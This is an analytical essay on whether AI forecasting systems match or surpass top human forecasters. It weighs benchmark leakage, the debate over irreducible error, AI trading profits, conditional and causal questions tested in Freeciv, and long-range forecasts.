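*AIA Forecaster* made a more careful claim in November 2025, that Bridgewater's system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and was the first verified case of expert-level AI forecasting at scale. On the 498 ForecastBench questions that superforecasters had answered in 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median. The superforecasters' figure was 0.096 in the original study, presumably because fewer outcomes were known then.

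The system's lead of 0.0034 adds up to about 1.7 Brier points over 498 questions. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens loses 0.81 points, so leaks that gave away two or three surprising outcomes would be enough to produce the whole lead. Bridgewater's researchers checked for leaks and concluded that their results were sound. But they also compared search methods on ForecastBench questions, and a design that does well on a set of past questions may do so partly because it happens to suit them.

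Their system also did worse on a harder test, in which it forecast 322 busy prediction markets from spring 2025 at five different dates each. It scored 0.1258, while the market prices scored 0.1106 (lower is better). On ForecastBench, the system had matched superforecasters, who beat the market there. These results can both be true because the question sets differ, but trailing the market on the harder test suggests that the claim of expert-level forecasting was too general.

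In hindsight, Bridgewater was early rather than badly wrong. In January 2026, the best systems on ForecastBench's live leaderboard still trailed the superforecasters by 0.017, and they caught up that July. Either Bridgewater was eight months ahead of everyone else or the backtest made its system look somewhat better than it was. The first explanation is more plausible here than it was for 539, because Bridgewater's system did about as well as the market in a small live test.

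In a newer comparison, published in October 2026, Wang and colleagues found that the best AI agents matched Polymarket's accuracy. Three agents scored slightly above the market, but on only 54 questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benchmark's questions were written with the outcomes visible. The result is believable mainly because AI agents had already shown similar accuracy in live contests.

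### History happens only once

Developers can generate as many forecasting questions as they like, but only from a limited amount of history. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that has to forecast US politics in 2025 using only information from 2023. Suppose many of the events each have a 90% chance of happening if one candidate wins the 2024 election and a 10% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster that bets on one candidate winning says 90% each time and scores 0.09 if the bet is right and 0.73 if it's wrong, an average of 0.41.

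The gambler is a much worse forecaster but beats the honest one half the time. Some people gamble deliberately. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest said he had arranged his answers "to maximize my probability of winning". On a benchmark with many entrants, some will make the right bet by accident, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell them from good forecasters until the entrants are tested on a different period.

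A weak connection between questions is enough to cause trouble. If scores on 10,000 questions have an average correlation of just 0.01 with one another, they say only as much about a forecaster's average accuracy as

10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 99 independent questions.

The same applies to training. A model that practises on an economic boom may learn to expect growth, and adding more questions about the boom won't correct that. It may also learn facts that help with other questions in the set. If it trains on who won an election and then gets a question about the primaries, it is no longer forecasting. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model always knows recent events and practises only on short-range forecasts. (Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.)

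The problem is worse for better models, because their training data is more recent. If a model's data ends in January and in April a company starts training it on the outcomes of forecasting questions, only three months of events are new to the model, so it can't practise on questions that take longer than that to resolve. An older model has a longer period to practise on but starts out as a weaker forecaster.

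*FutureWorld* (2026), a training system, avoids leakage by returning to live questions. A model predicts real future events, the system stores the model's reasoning, and the reward follows once the outcomes are known. Three open models improved this way. The method works with any model, however new, but it brings back the wait for outcomes that pastcasting was meant to avoid.

### Whether slow feedback caused a delay

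Slow feedback has probably delayed AI forecasting by months rather than years. According to Thinking Machines, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments up to March 2026 combined good research with general models that, as far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained specifically to forecast. Mantic finished fourth in the fall Metaculus Cup with such a system. So AI got close to the best human forecasters largely with skills it had learned from other tasks, including reasoning that companies developed on maths and code, where feedback is fast.

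Outcome-based training helps, so forecasting would presumably have improved sooner if outcomes had been as easy to get as test results for a program. Mantic's gain equaled about half a year of general progress. But the published gains are for small or medium-sized models that caught up with larger ones, and a model that already forecasts well may have less to learn. Nobody has published results for a leading model trained on outcomes at the scale that companies use for programming. If such training would lift the best models well above superforecasters, slow feedback has been a bigger obstacle than it now appears.

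Slow outcomes have a much clearer effect on verification. Researchers used backtests to claim parity in 2024 and again in 2025, but live benchmarks couldn't support the claim until the middle of 2026. A developer who changes a forecasting system can run a backtest the same day but must wait 50 days for a place on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one the system uses.

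## How much room there is above the best human forecasters

Better training can take AI past the best human forecasters only if those forecasters still make avoidable errors. Narayanan and Kapoor think they make few. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident of this for teams of people using simple automated tools.

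Narayanan and Kapoor base the prediction on their view of where computers beat people. Chess programs win because they calculate much faster than anyone can. In their view, few real tasks depend on that kind of speed, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow tool and stay in charge of the rest. In forecasting, they think most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

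The plateau version of the claim rests on this argument. The tie in 2026 can't settle it, because AI has to match people first, whether it then plateaus or keeps improving.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have given people the best possible Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that they had never meant a biological limit. People forecast better when they have better polls, training and tools, so irreducible error isn't a fixed number. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation. They think a trained team with fairly simple tools can already get almost everything out of the available data.

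This makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test. A team allowed to use any AI system can submit that system's forecast as its own, so no AI could beat the team by much. The original wording avoids this problem if "simple" tools exclude language models that can forecast by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If AI led only because it was better calibrated, they could reasonably say this was not what they meant.

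They made the same prediction about persuasion, but only about persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had already noted that people often give to charity voluntarily. AI's success at raising donations is therefore weak evidence against that prediction.

In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan stood by the general framework, barring a discontinuity such as AI systems improving themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their main essays up to August 2026, and none has a title about forecasting. It isn't clear what they think of AI matching the best human forecasters.

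### Why scores don't reveal the limit

Even a forecaster who always knows the true chance q has an expected Brier score of q(1−q), which is above zero unless the outcome is certain. Measuring that term would settle the disagreement, but scores alone aren't enough to separate it from avoidable error.

If a forecaster gives the challenger a 30% chance in each of 1,000 elections, and the challenger wins 300, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. If every election really was a 30% gamble, nobody could have done better except by luck. But if the challenger won exactly when early voting rose in certain districts, someone who had noticed this would have scored a perfect 0. The forecaster's record is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it how much room there was to improve.

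A good score puts an upper bound on irreducible error. If the best forecaster averages 0.10 over enough questions, irreducible error can't be much more than 0.10 on those questions. Each new record lowers the bound, but we can't tell from a record whether it will be beaten.

The superforecasters scored 0.096 in ForecastBench's first round. If 0.090 of that was irreducible error, a perfect forecaster would have beaten them by 0.006, or about four months of AI progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated. If only 0.050 was irreducible, the gap would have been 0.046, or nearly three years of progress.

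Disagreement between forecasters tells us a little more. Suppose two people with the same information give probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the same event. Whatever the true chance is, their average penalty for missing it is at least

(p₁ − p₂)² ÷ 4.

The two careful people who gave the coalition government a 35% and a 64% chance of falling therefore had an average avoidable error of at least 0.021. This is a large error for individual forecasts. But if one was too low and the other too high, their average forecast might have been exactly right, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger for teams than for individuals.

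Combining forecasts can also show that a group hasn't reached the limit of accuracy. Adding Bridgewater's AI forecasts to the prices of busy markets improved on the prices alone by about 0.005. Unless that was due to luck or to choosing the weights after the fact, at least that much of the market's error was avoidable. The same test would be more informative if it were run on a good team of superforecasters, whose forecasts might leave less room for improvement.

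The limit also depends on how far ahead people forecast. The Hindustan Times gives the example of weather forecasts, which become no better than random about 15 days out because the atmosphere is chaotic. Election forecasts have no known comparable cutoff.

### Football games and film revenues

Daniel Reeves argues that human forecasters may already be close to the limit. He cites a 2010 study, which he published with Goel and colleagues, that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' error was about 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for film revenues. If a market of motivated people can hardly beat a simple formula, perhaps the remaining error is due to chance.

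In his August 2026 reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. Most of the essay is about how far beyond them it would go.

The percentages are cuts in root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The equivalent cuts in squared error, which the Brier score measures, are about twice as large, so 3% becomes about 6% and 6% becomes about 12%.

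They also depend on what the simple formula already knows. For football, a model that knew only which team was at home had an error of 14.5 points. Adding both teams' win-loss records reduced the error by 0.8, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. As Alexander says, the market's contribution was half as large as that of knowing how good the teams were. (He calls these percentage points, but they are almost certainly points on the scoreboard. Win probabilities with an error of only 14.5 percentage points would be close to perfect foresight.)

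The film model used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people had searched for it online, which were already enough to distinguish a Disney blockbuster from an independent film on three screens. The study also measured revenue on a logarithmic scale, where a 6% improvement is more impressive than it sounds.

Alexander's main objection is that sport is designed to be hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a contest with an obvious winner. Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this and repeated the comparison on games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the total. The best market had an error of 13.0 points and the model based on records had 13.5, so the market's error was still only about 4% lower. Alexander isn't convinced,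 because the odds in even the most lopsided football game might be 90-10, whereas some geopolitical questions are 99-1 or more.

His best evidence is that Metaculus Pros beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while markets in the football data beat it by only 0.04. So the Pros have already removed three times as much error as the football result suggests is possible.

However, guessing 50% is an unfairly weak baseline in geopolitics, where most of the events people ask about don't happen. If 30% of them happen, someone who says 30% every time scores 0.21 instead of 0.25. That improvement of 0.04 matches the football markets' and takes no insight into individual events. The Pros would still beat 0.21 by 0.09, about twice the football markets' improvement.

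The limit for football therefore doesn't apply to geopolitics, but this doesn't show that much avoidable error is left in geopolitics. The Pros may have reduced error by 0.13 because geopolitical events are fairly predictable, and that may be nearly all the reduction possible.

The gap between markets and simple models may be small because both are near the limit, or because both miss the same things. Alexander asked an AI coding assistant to repeat the football study with recent bets from Polymarket and Kalshi, and it found almost the same result, although these markets are far larger than those of 2010. That would suggest sports markets are near their limit, but he couldn't follow the assistant's reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

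### Alexander's three estimates of the limit

Alexander then estimates how high AI might go on Metaculus's skill scale. On this scale, always answering 50% scores about −20, the Pros score about 35, and perfect foresight scores about 100. He places Samotsvety, a well-known team of top forecasters, at 40 to 50. Each of his estimates for AI, which he calls anchors, assumes that AI's advantage over the best people will be about as large as some earlier advance.

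In the sports anchor, AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study. In the Samotsvety anchor, AI improves on Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters. The chess anchor uses the handicap that chess programs can now give top players, about 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. He equates this with three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and then with three times the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros.

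Alexander illustrates these scores by imagining a market that puts a 50% probability on an event that will happen, and asking what probability the AI would give on average. The last two columns follow from his figures if the AI is well calibrated.

| Anchor | Highest AI score | AI's average forecast | Typical distance from the market | Brier improvement on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 0.02 |
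| Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 0.03 |
| Chess | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 0.06 |

Alexander treats this as an improvement of 4 to 12 percentage points and says that it might sound disappointing. But the averages hide how useful the AI would be. Suppose that, of the events the market prices at 50%, the AI gives half a 64% chance and half a 36% chance, and is right about both groups. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so its average forecast for them is

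0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.54.

At the sports anchor, an AI that averages only 54% would move typical forecasts by 14 points in the right direction. Someone who paid 50 cents for contracts that pay a dollar 64% of the time would make 28% per bet before fees. If even this anchor is right, the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform people is probably wrong.

But the anchors are rough. Alexander calls the conversions "napkin math" and says they relied increasingly on input from AI systems. He also says the real limit could be totally different if AI turns out to be a much bigger or smaller advance than the ones he uses for comparison.

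All three anchors appear to start from Samotsvety's score, which is uncertain. The team's own record suggests 50, but Alexander describes the page that reports it as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic. We can approximately reconstruct his calculations and see what happens with the lower number:

| Anchor | Assumed gain | Limit if Samotsvety scores 50 | Limit if Samotsvety scores 40 |
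|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 12% of the distance to perfect foresight | 56 | 47 |
| Samotsvety | Samotsvety's lead over the Pros | 65 | 45 |
| Chess | Three times that lead | 95 | 55 |

His published figure for chess is 85, so he may have used a score slightly below 50 for it. Lowering one self-reported score by ten points cuts the chess anchor by 40 points. With Samotsvety at 40, the AI's average forecast in his market example would be roughly 52% to 55% instead of 54% to 62%. The bottom of that range corresponds to a Brier improvement of about 0.01, which Narayanan and Kapoor might not call meaningful.

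A worse problem with the chess anchor is that chess has no dice or hidden information, so a good enough player could in principle work out the result of any position with perfect play. In forecasting, chance may set a limit well short of perfect foresight, and the two sides disagree about whether it does. We therefore can't use the size of a program's lead in chess to estimate how much chance is left in an election. Alexander's draft readers objected that chess is unusually easy for AI to practise. He answers that he is asking how close top people are to optimal play, not how easily AI can learn. That meets their objection but doesn't address the role of chance in forecasting.

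An AI with a score of 85 would also have covered over three-quarters of the distance from the Pros to perfect foresight, which seems very optimistic for questions about wars and elections. The sports and Samotsvety anchors are more believable, but they too are based only on the assumption that the next advance will resemble an earlier one, and none of the anchors measures irreducible error.

### Whether trading profits show room for improvement

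If AI systems make money in prediction markets, at least some prices contain avoidable errors. According to the Hindustan Times, a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The newspaper also reports that FutureSearch's AI had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio.

The Preseen developer multiplied his money about 55,000 times, or nearly 16 doublings. He wouldn't have needed extraordinary foresight to do this if he could keep reinvesting his winnings. Suppose he bet on one even-money contract at a time and always staked the share of his money that makes it grow fastest. With a 64% chance of winning each bet, that share is 28%, and he would need about 275 bets, or nine a week. With a 55% chance, he would need around 2,200, or ten a day. Astral Codex Ten says that AI can bet on hundreds of markets every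 week, so even a small advantage could produce a huge return from such a small start.

Luck is also a possible but less likely explanation. In a fair market, nobody has more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money by 55,000. If 300,000 people tried it, about five could succeed without any skill. Most traders don't take such risks, so the number of lucky winners would presumably be smaller. But we heard about this developer because he won, and anyone whose AI lost the first $35 had little reason to tell a reporter. A list of his bets would show whether he won a few enormous gambles or hundreds of smaller ones.

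FutureSearch's 6% is easier to explain by chance. If it came from equal bets at even odds, FutureSearch would have needed about 1,100 bets for a 6% gain to be twice its standard error. With 100 bets, luck alone would produce a gain at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The company also claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market rising. Alexander believes such claims but acknowledges that this one could be luck.

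Even if all these profits came from skill, they would show only that AI can beat some market prices. Many of Kalshi's markets are small, and a price set by a few casual traders may be far worse than a superforecaster's estimate. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that language models added most to existing forecasts where few people had taken part. The AI system in the Financial Times comparison only matched the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, which many professionals trade on.

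Traders can also make money from speed. If a court publishes a ruling at noon and the market takes ten minutes to react, a bot that reads the ruling first can profit without being better than anyone at judging what courts will do. A trader can also profit when prices in two related markets are inconsistent, without knowing which price is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI is faster and more diligent than people and still maintain that it won't forecast better than people who have time to think.

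The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his success because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. If AI traders remove most of the errors from market prices, their profits will fall whether or not they are near the limit of what anyone can know. So neither falling profits nor the large profits of 2026 are good evidence about whether forecasting has a ceiling.

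Alexander argues that the profits are consistent with AI only tying the best human forecasters, because those forecasters probably beat the markets too. To show that it is possible to do better than them, AI would have to make more accurate forecasts than they do on the same markets at the same moment. The amounts won and lost can't provide that comparison, but trading records could if the platforms published them.

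### Results that would favour each side

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he has never found a decisive refutation of the prediction that AI forecasting will stop at the human level, and he considers it a great test of what AI will do in other skills. He expects a good idea of whether AI forecasting has stopped there within a year, and a decisive answer within two.

His timetable is reasonable. The bot team and the Pro team were level in Metaculus's summer 2026 season. If the bots keep gaining about 0.9 points a month and the Pros don't improve, the bots would lead by roughly 11 points after one year and 22 after two. The uncertainty in recent seasons has been about 4 to 6 points either way, so one season could be enough to detect an 11-point lead. The trend implies a gain of three or four points between the spring and summer seasons. The bots gained one point, but the uncertainty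 was too large to conclude that their progress had slowed.

If AI systems beat a team of Pros by ten points on geopolitical questions in two consecutive seasons, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. They would have a good case if the lead stayed below about three points until late 2028 while the same systems kept improving at other difficult tasks. Three points is slightly more than a forecaster loses by saying 60% when the true chance is 70%.

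ForecastBench's new superforecaster round is another chance to see whether AI has pulled ahead of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute said in July that its results fit AI matching superforecasters better than AI beating them, but that the superforecaster median was a reference point that AI might exceed. A clear AI win in the new round would be strong evidence against the ceiling prediction. A tie would be much weaker evidence for it, because this would be only the first direct comparison with AI systems this strong.

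Contest organizers should also recalibrate both sides' forecasts in the same way, using earlier questions. Any lead that AI keeps after that would come from better discrimination rather than a minor human weakness in calibration. Having some Pros work without language models would also help, since the Pros' use of AI may be hiding the bots' progress.

AI forecasting could level off before it reaches the limit of how predictable the future is, because AI companies run out of suitable training questions or every leading system makes the same mistakes. Combining the AI forecasts with those of the best human team would help show whether this has happened. If the combination is clearly more accurate than the AI forecasts alone, the AI systems have not reached the limit.

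## Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Most comparisons between AI systems and top forecasters use clearly worded questions that resolve within a few months. People making decisions often need other kinds of forecast, such as what a policy would do or whether a charity's project will have worked by 2040. AI could match superforecasters on ordinary questions and still trail them on these, as the residue version of the claim predicts. But this could only happen if people are good at such forecasts, and there is surprisingly little evidence that they are.

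### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely B is if A happens, for instance how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The probability is

P(B given A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A).

If the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 6% chance that they win and the market then crashes, the chance of a crash given a Democratic win is 12%.

The most direct evidence that AI is bad at conditional questions is second-hand. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. It looked to him like "some kind of weird misunderstanding", as if the systems hadn't quite grasped the concept. He doesn't describe the questions or give any scores, so we can't tell from his account how large the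 gap was. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure.

The first round of *ForecastBench* asked models for the probabilities of all four combinations of two events (both, neither, or only one of them), which together imply the conditional probabilities. The models did much worse than the superforecasters' score, but that score came from treating the events in each pair as independent. This assumes that P(B given A) equals P(B), so the score involved no conditional reasoning. It was probably good because the events in many pairs had little to do with each other. Losing to a rule that ignores every connection was embarrassing for the models of 2024, but the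 result doesn't show how well people reason about conditional probabilities.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models have difficulty with conditional reasoning itself. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on exercises with probability distributions and found that they consistently did worse with conditional distributions than with joint ones. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried various prompts on 100 ordinary ForecastBench questions. A superforecaster wrote one of the prompts, with instructions to reason with conditional odds. It made the forecasts worse, and it was the only prompt with a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Neither study asked conditional questions about real events, and newer models may have less difficulty.

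Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a question counts only if its condition comes true. Prediction markets have to refund the bets when it doesn't. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 660 scored questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 60% from one who correctly says 70%. If each condition has a one-in-five chance of coming true, it takes about 3,300 conditional questions to get 660 that count.

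A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs, and the forecasts that go unscored may be the ones that mattered most. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of climate scientists who predict global temperatures under several pollution scenarios, of which at most one will occur. It adds that the forecast itself can influence which condition occurs. If an AI adviser warns that a policy would be a disaster, the government may drop the policy, and then nobody finds out whether the adviser was right.

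### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal one

Forecasting companies already sell answers to both conditional and causal questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one tool for asking what happens if the world turns out a certain way, and to another if they control the condition, such as which supplier to choose. This distinction is important, but the page offers no evidence about how accurate either tool is.

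Alexander's example is whether a Democratic win in 2026 would make the economy worse in 2027. Suppose the economy before the election is as likely to be bad as good, voters usually turn to the Democrats when it is bad, and the winner makes no difference to what happens next. In 1,000 such elections, we would expect:

| Economy before the election | Winner | Elections | Bad economy a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
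| Bad | Democrats | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Bad | Republicans | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Good | Democrats | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Good | Republicans | 400 | 80 (20%) |

A bad economy follows 300 of the Democrats' 500 wins (60%) and 150 of the Republicans' 500 wins (30%). A forecaster who gives those probabilities has answered both conditional questions perfectly. But the true effect of voting for Democrats is zero, so anyone who reads the difference as that effect is wrong by 30 percentage points.

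To get the causal answer, imagine setting the winner by hand and leaving the earlier economy as it was. Statisticians write this as "do":

P(bad economy given do(Democrats win)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%.

The same calculation for the Republicans also gives 45%.

Prediction markets struggle with this because they can pay out only on events that people can observe. An AI system doesn't have this restriction, so Alexander asked whether someone could just tell it to answer the causal question. The experts weren't enthusiastic, but they pointed out that a causal forecast can be made by combining conditional ones, like those in the rows of the table. With ten yes-or-no variables instead of one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations for each election result. That is too many forecasts to ask of a person, but an AI system only needs more computing time. At least one company does something similar,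 though according to Alexander nobody has studied how well it works.

It can work only if the variables include whatever influences both the election and the economy. If the forecaster leaves out the earlier economy, the false 30-point effect returns. Including some variables also makes the answer worse. If a Democratic win hurt the economy by lowering business confidence, a forecaster who held confidence constant would remove the effect they were trying to measure. So the forecaster still needs a good idea of what causes what before adding branches.

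Small effects are hard to detect even with the right variables. If two forecasts each have a typical error of five percentage points, and the errors are independent, their difference has a typical error of about seven points, which would hide a policy effect of two points.

### Replaying a strategy game

The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, whereas they cannot rerun an election with a different winner. Freeciv is a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars.

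In *ForecastBench-Sim*, software plays the first 60 turns of a game and produces a report with maps and about 300 lines of text and tables. Forecasters read it and answer questions such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The software then plays on and scores the answers. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and continue from there. They have tried two changes so far: switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

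Nine models made forecasts both with and without being told about the change, and the researchers scored both sets against the changed game. Being told about the change improved all nine models' forecasts in both tests. The average gain, presumably in Brier points, ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

The results of a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 look much worse. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the prompt included a dummy condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. The researchers cite this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself, not just to the word "if", but it also means that Opus forecast the changed game badly.

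These results are compatible because the gains are measured by comparing two forecasts of the same changed game. A model can forecast a changed game better when it knows about the change and still forecast it much worse than the original.

The researchers call the tests demonstrations, and they didn't give the causal questions to any people. In a small pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 ordinary questions about two games. Their combined error score was 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The pilot was too small to compare people with AI, but it doesn't show a human advantage. The first release also has no conditional questions without an intervention, so it can't yet show whether AI does worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, or worse still on causal ones.

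Alexander argues that real events are harder to forecast than Freeciv, but that the gaps between the three kinds of question might be about the same. That is a reasonable guess, though Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while a real government may change its strategy in response to a new policy. *ForecastBench-Sim* warns that skill at the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

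The game could also help measure irreducible error, which can't be measured from scores on real events. The researchers suggest continuing the same saved game many times with different random numbers. With 400 replays, they could estimate an event's true probability q to within about five percentage points and then calculate the irreducible error, q(1−q). This would show how much the best forecasters could still improve, though only in Freeciv.

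### Forecasts for decades ahead

Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench has questions about events up to ten years away. But the benchmark began in 2024, so by the end of 2026 it could only score forecasts made up to about two and a half years ahead.

AI systems readily make forecasts about the more distant future. For Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, after some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. It estimated a 7% chance after a five-minute run that used 212 sources and cost $8. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

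The three agreed closely, but they may have relied on many of the same facts, such as the failure of 50 years of vaccine research, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The outcome won't show which was most accurate. If colds don't halve, the two AI forecasts will get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.005 and 0.008.

According to FutureSearch's system, the project had to overcome several obstacles, including the biology, the short timetable, people's willingness to use the treatments, and the difficulty of measuring colds. If the project had a 50% chance of overcoming each of four obstacles, its chance of success would be 6%. At 60% each, it would be 13%, and at 70%, 24%. Long-range forecasts often depend on such chains, in which modest disagreements about each step lead to large disagreements about the result.

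In what may be the best-known study of long-range human forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Alexander calls a study of 25-year forecasts the lone bright spot in this area, but notes that it covers only people. It shows that some people had some skill on one of two topics, but it can't show that people are better than AI at long range.

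His ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it about them. One way would be to train a model only on old text, such as text written by 1930, and ask it to forecast the world of 1955. Researchers could score the forecasts immediately. But there is far less old text than modern text, so a poor result might only mean that the model was weak in general. The usual problems of backtesting would also apply. A modern preface to an old book could leak the outcome, and a single war could determine hundreds of the answers.

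Simulations and historical data provide some evidence on how forecasts get worse as they look further ahead. In the strategy game Freeciv, nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

The inverse scaling in *Is Capability a Liability?* appeared when models had to forecast a range of possible values far ahead. At 30 turns ahead, models with higher general capability made better forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.67), but at 210 turns ahead they made worse ones (−0.42). To find out why, the researchers generated artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them. More capable models again did worse (−0.62), but they did better when growth was linear before a similar drop (0.61). The stronger models seem to have recognised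 the exponential growth and extended it too far.

The pattern also appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, where more capable models forecast more accurately two weeks ahead but less accurately 20 weeks ahead. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

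Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. Suppose the question is whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, and two forecasters say 80%. They get the same score even if one thinks 5,000 cases are possible and the other thinks 5 million are. When the researchers converted the models' ranges into yes-or-no forecasts, the more capable models scored better again. A benchmark with only yes-or-no questions could therefore show steady progress while the most capable models got worse at judging how bad an epidemic might become.

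The outlook for AI is a little better than this suggests. In the tests on artificial and historical data, models had very little room to reason and often saw only unlabelled numbers. Telling them that the numbers were Covid cases in a named country reversed the pattern, although similar information didn't help with hyperinflation. The study also compares models only with one another, not with people, who might have made the same mistakes.

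The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives another reason to expect a human lead. Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, says one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI on familiar, near-term questions. But the forecaster thinks he would have a huge advantage in a world transformed by advanced AI, where creative thinking would matter more than precedent. Schwarz thinks AI will learn to think creatively too, and says people aren't particularly good at imagining such a world either. Schwarz sells AI forecasts, and the forecaster is judging his own talent, so neither opinion is strong evidence. Anyone who claims that people still lead at long range should have scores for both people and AI on the same questions.

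### Forecasting AI progress

Some forecasts about AI itself have already resolved, and they were too low. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. In another of the institute's examples, the forecast for AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, was 14%, but AI reached 33%.

Hadshar and the institute report that the tournament's median superforecaster expected an AI system that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test and three other tests by 2060, while the median expert said 2046. Either forecast could still be right. Forecasters last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

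Alexander's newest example is less clear-cut. He writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 papers by the model behind its September claim about one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. But a company's claim isn't an accepted proof, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. Even a correct proof wouldn't by itself show that the forecast was bad, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20.

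Forecasters may have made a single large mistake. AI skills tend to improve together, so someone who underestimates the overall pace will be wrong about many of them at once. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 milestones a 5% chance each, and five of them happen. If the milestones were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see five or more happen only about one time in 390. But if there was a 10% chance of fast progress, which would give each milestone a 32% chance, and each otherwise had a 2% chance, the average would still be 5%, yet five or more would happen about one time in 12, so the forecaster may just have been unlucky.

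That explanation works better for one year than for several. After seeing five milestones happen, the forecaster should be almost certain that progress is fast. If it stays fast, the forecaster should give each of the next 20 milestones about a 32% chance. Someone who goes back to 5% and is wrong again can't explain the second error by the same bad luck. Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which counts against explaining the errors as a single mistake. However, a list of striking forecasting failures can leave out the milestones that AI didn't reach, so a fair test would need all the forecasts.

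The other reading is that the usual method, a base rate with slight adjustments, doesn't suit AI. If a measure of AI capability goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 in successive years, its average yearly increase is 3.75, so a forecaster who expects another average year predicts about 20. One who believes that capability doubles every year predicts 32. In most fields, people who reason from one big idea forecast badly, but in AI, forecasts based on the idea that more computing power brings predictable improvement have done well.

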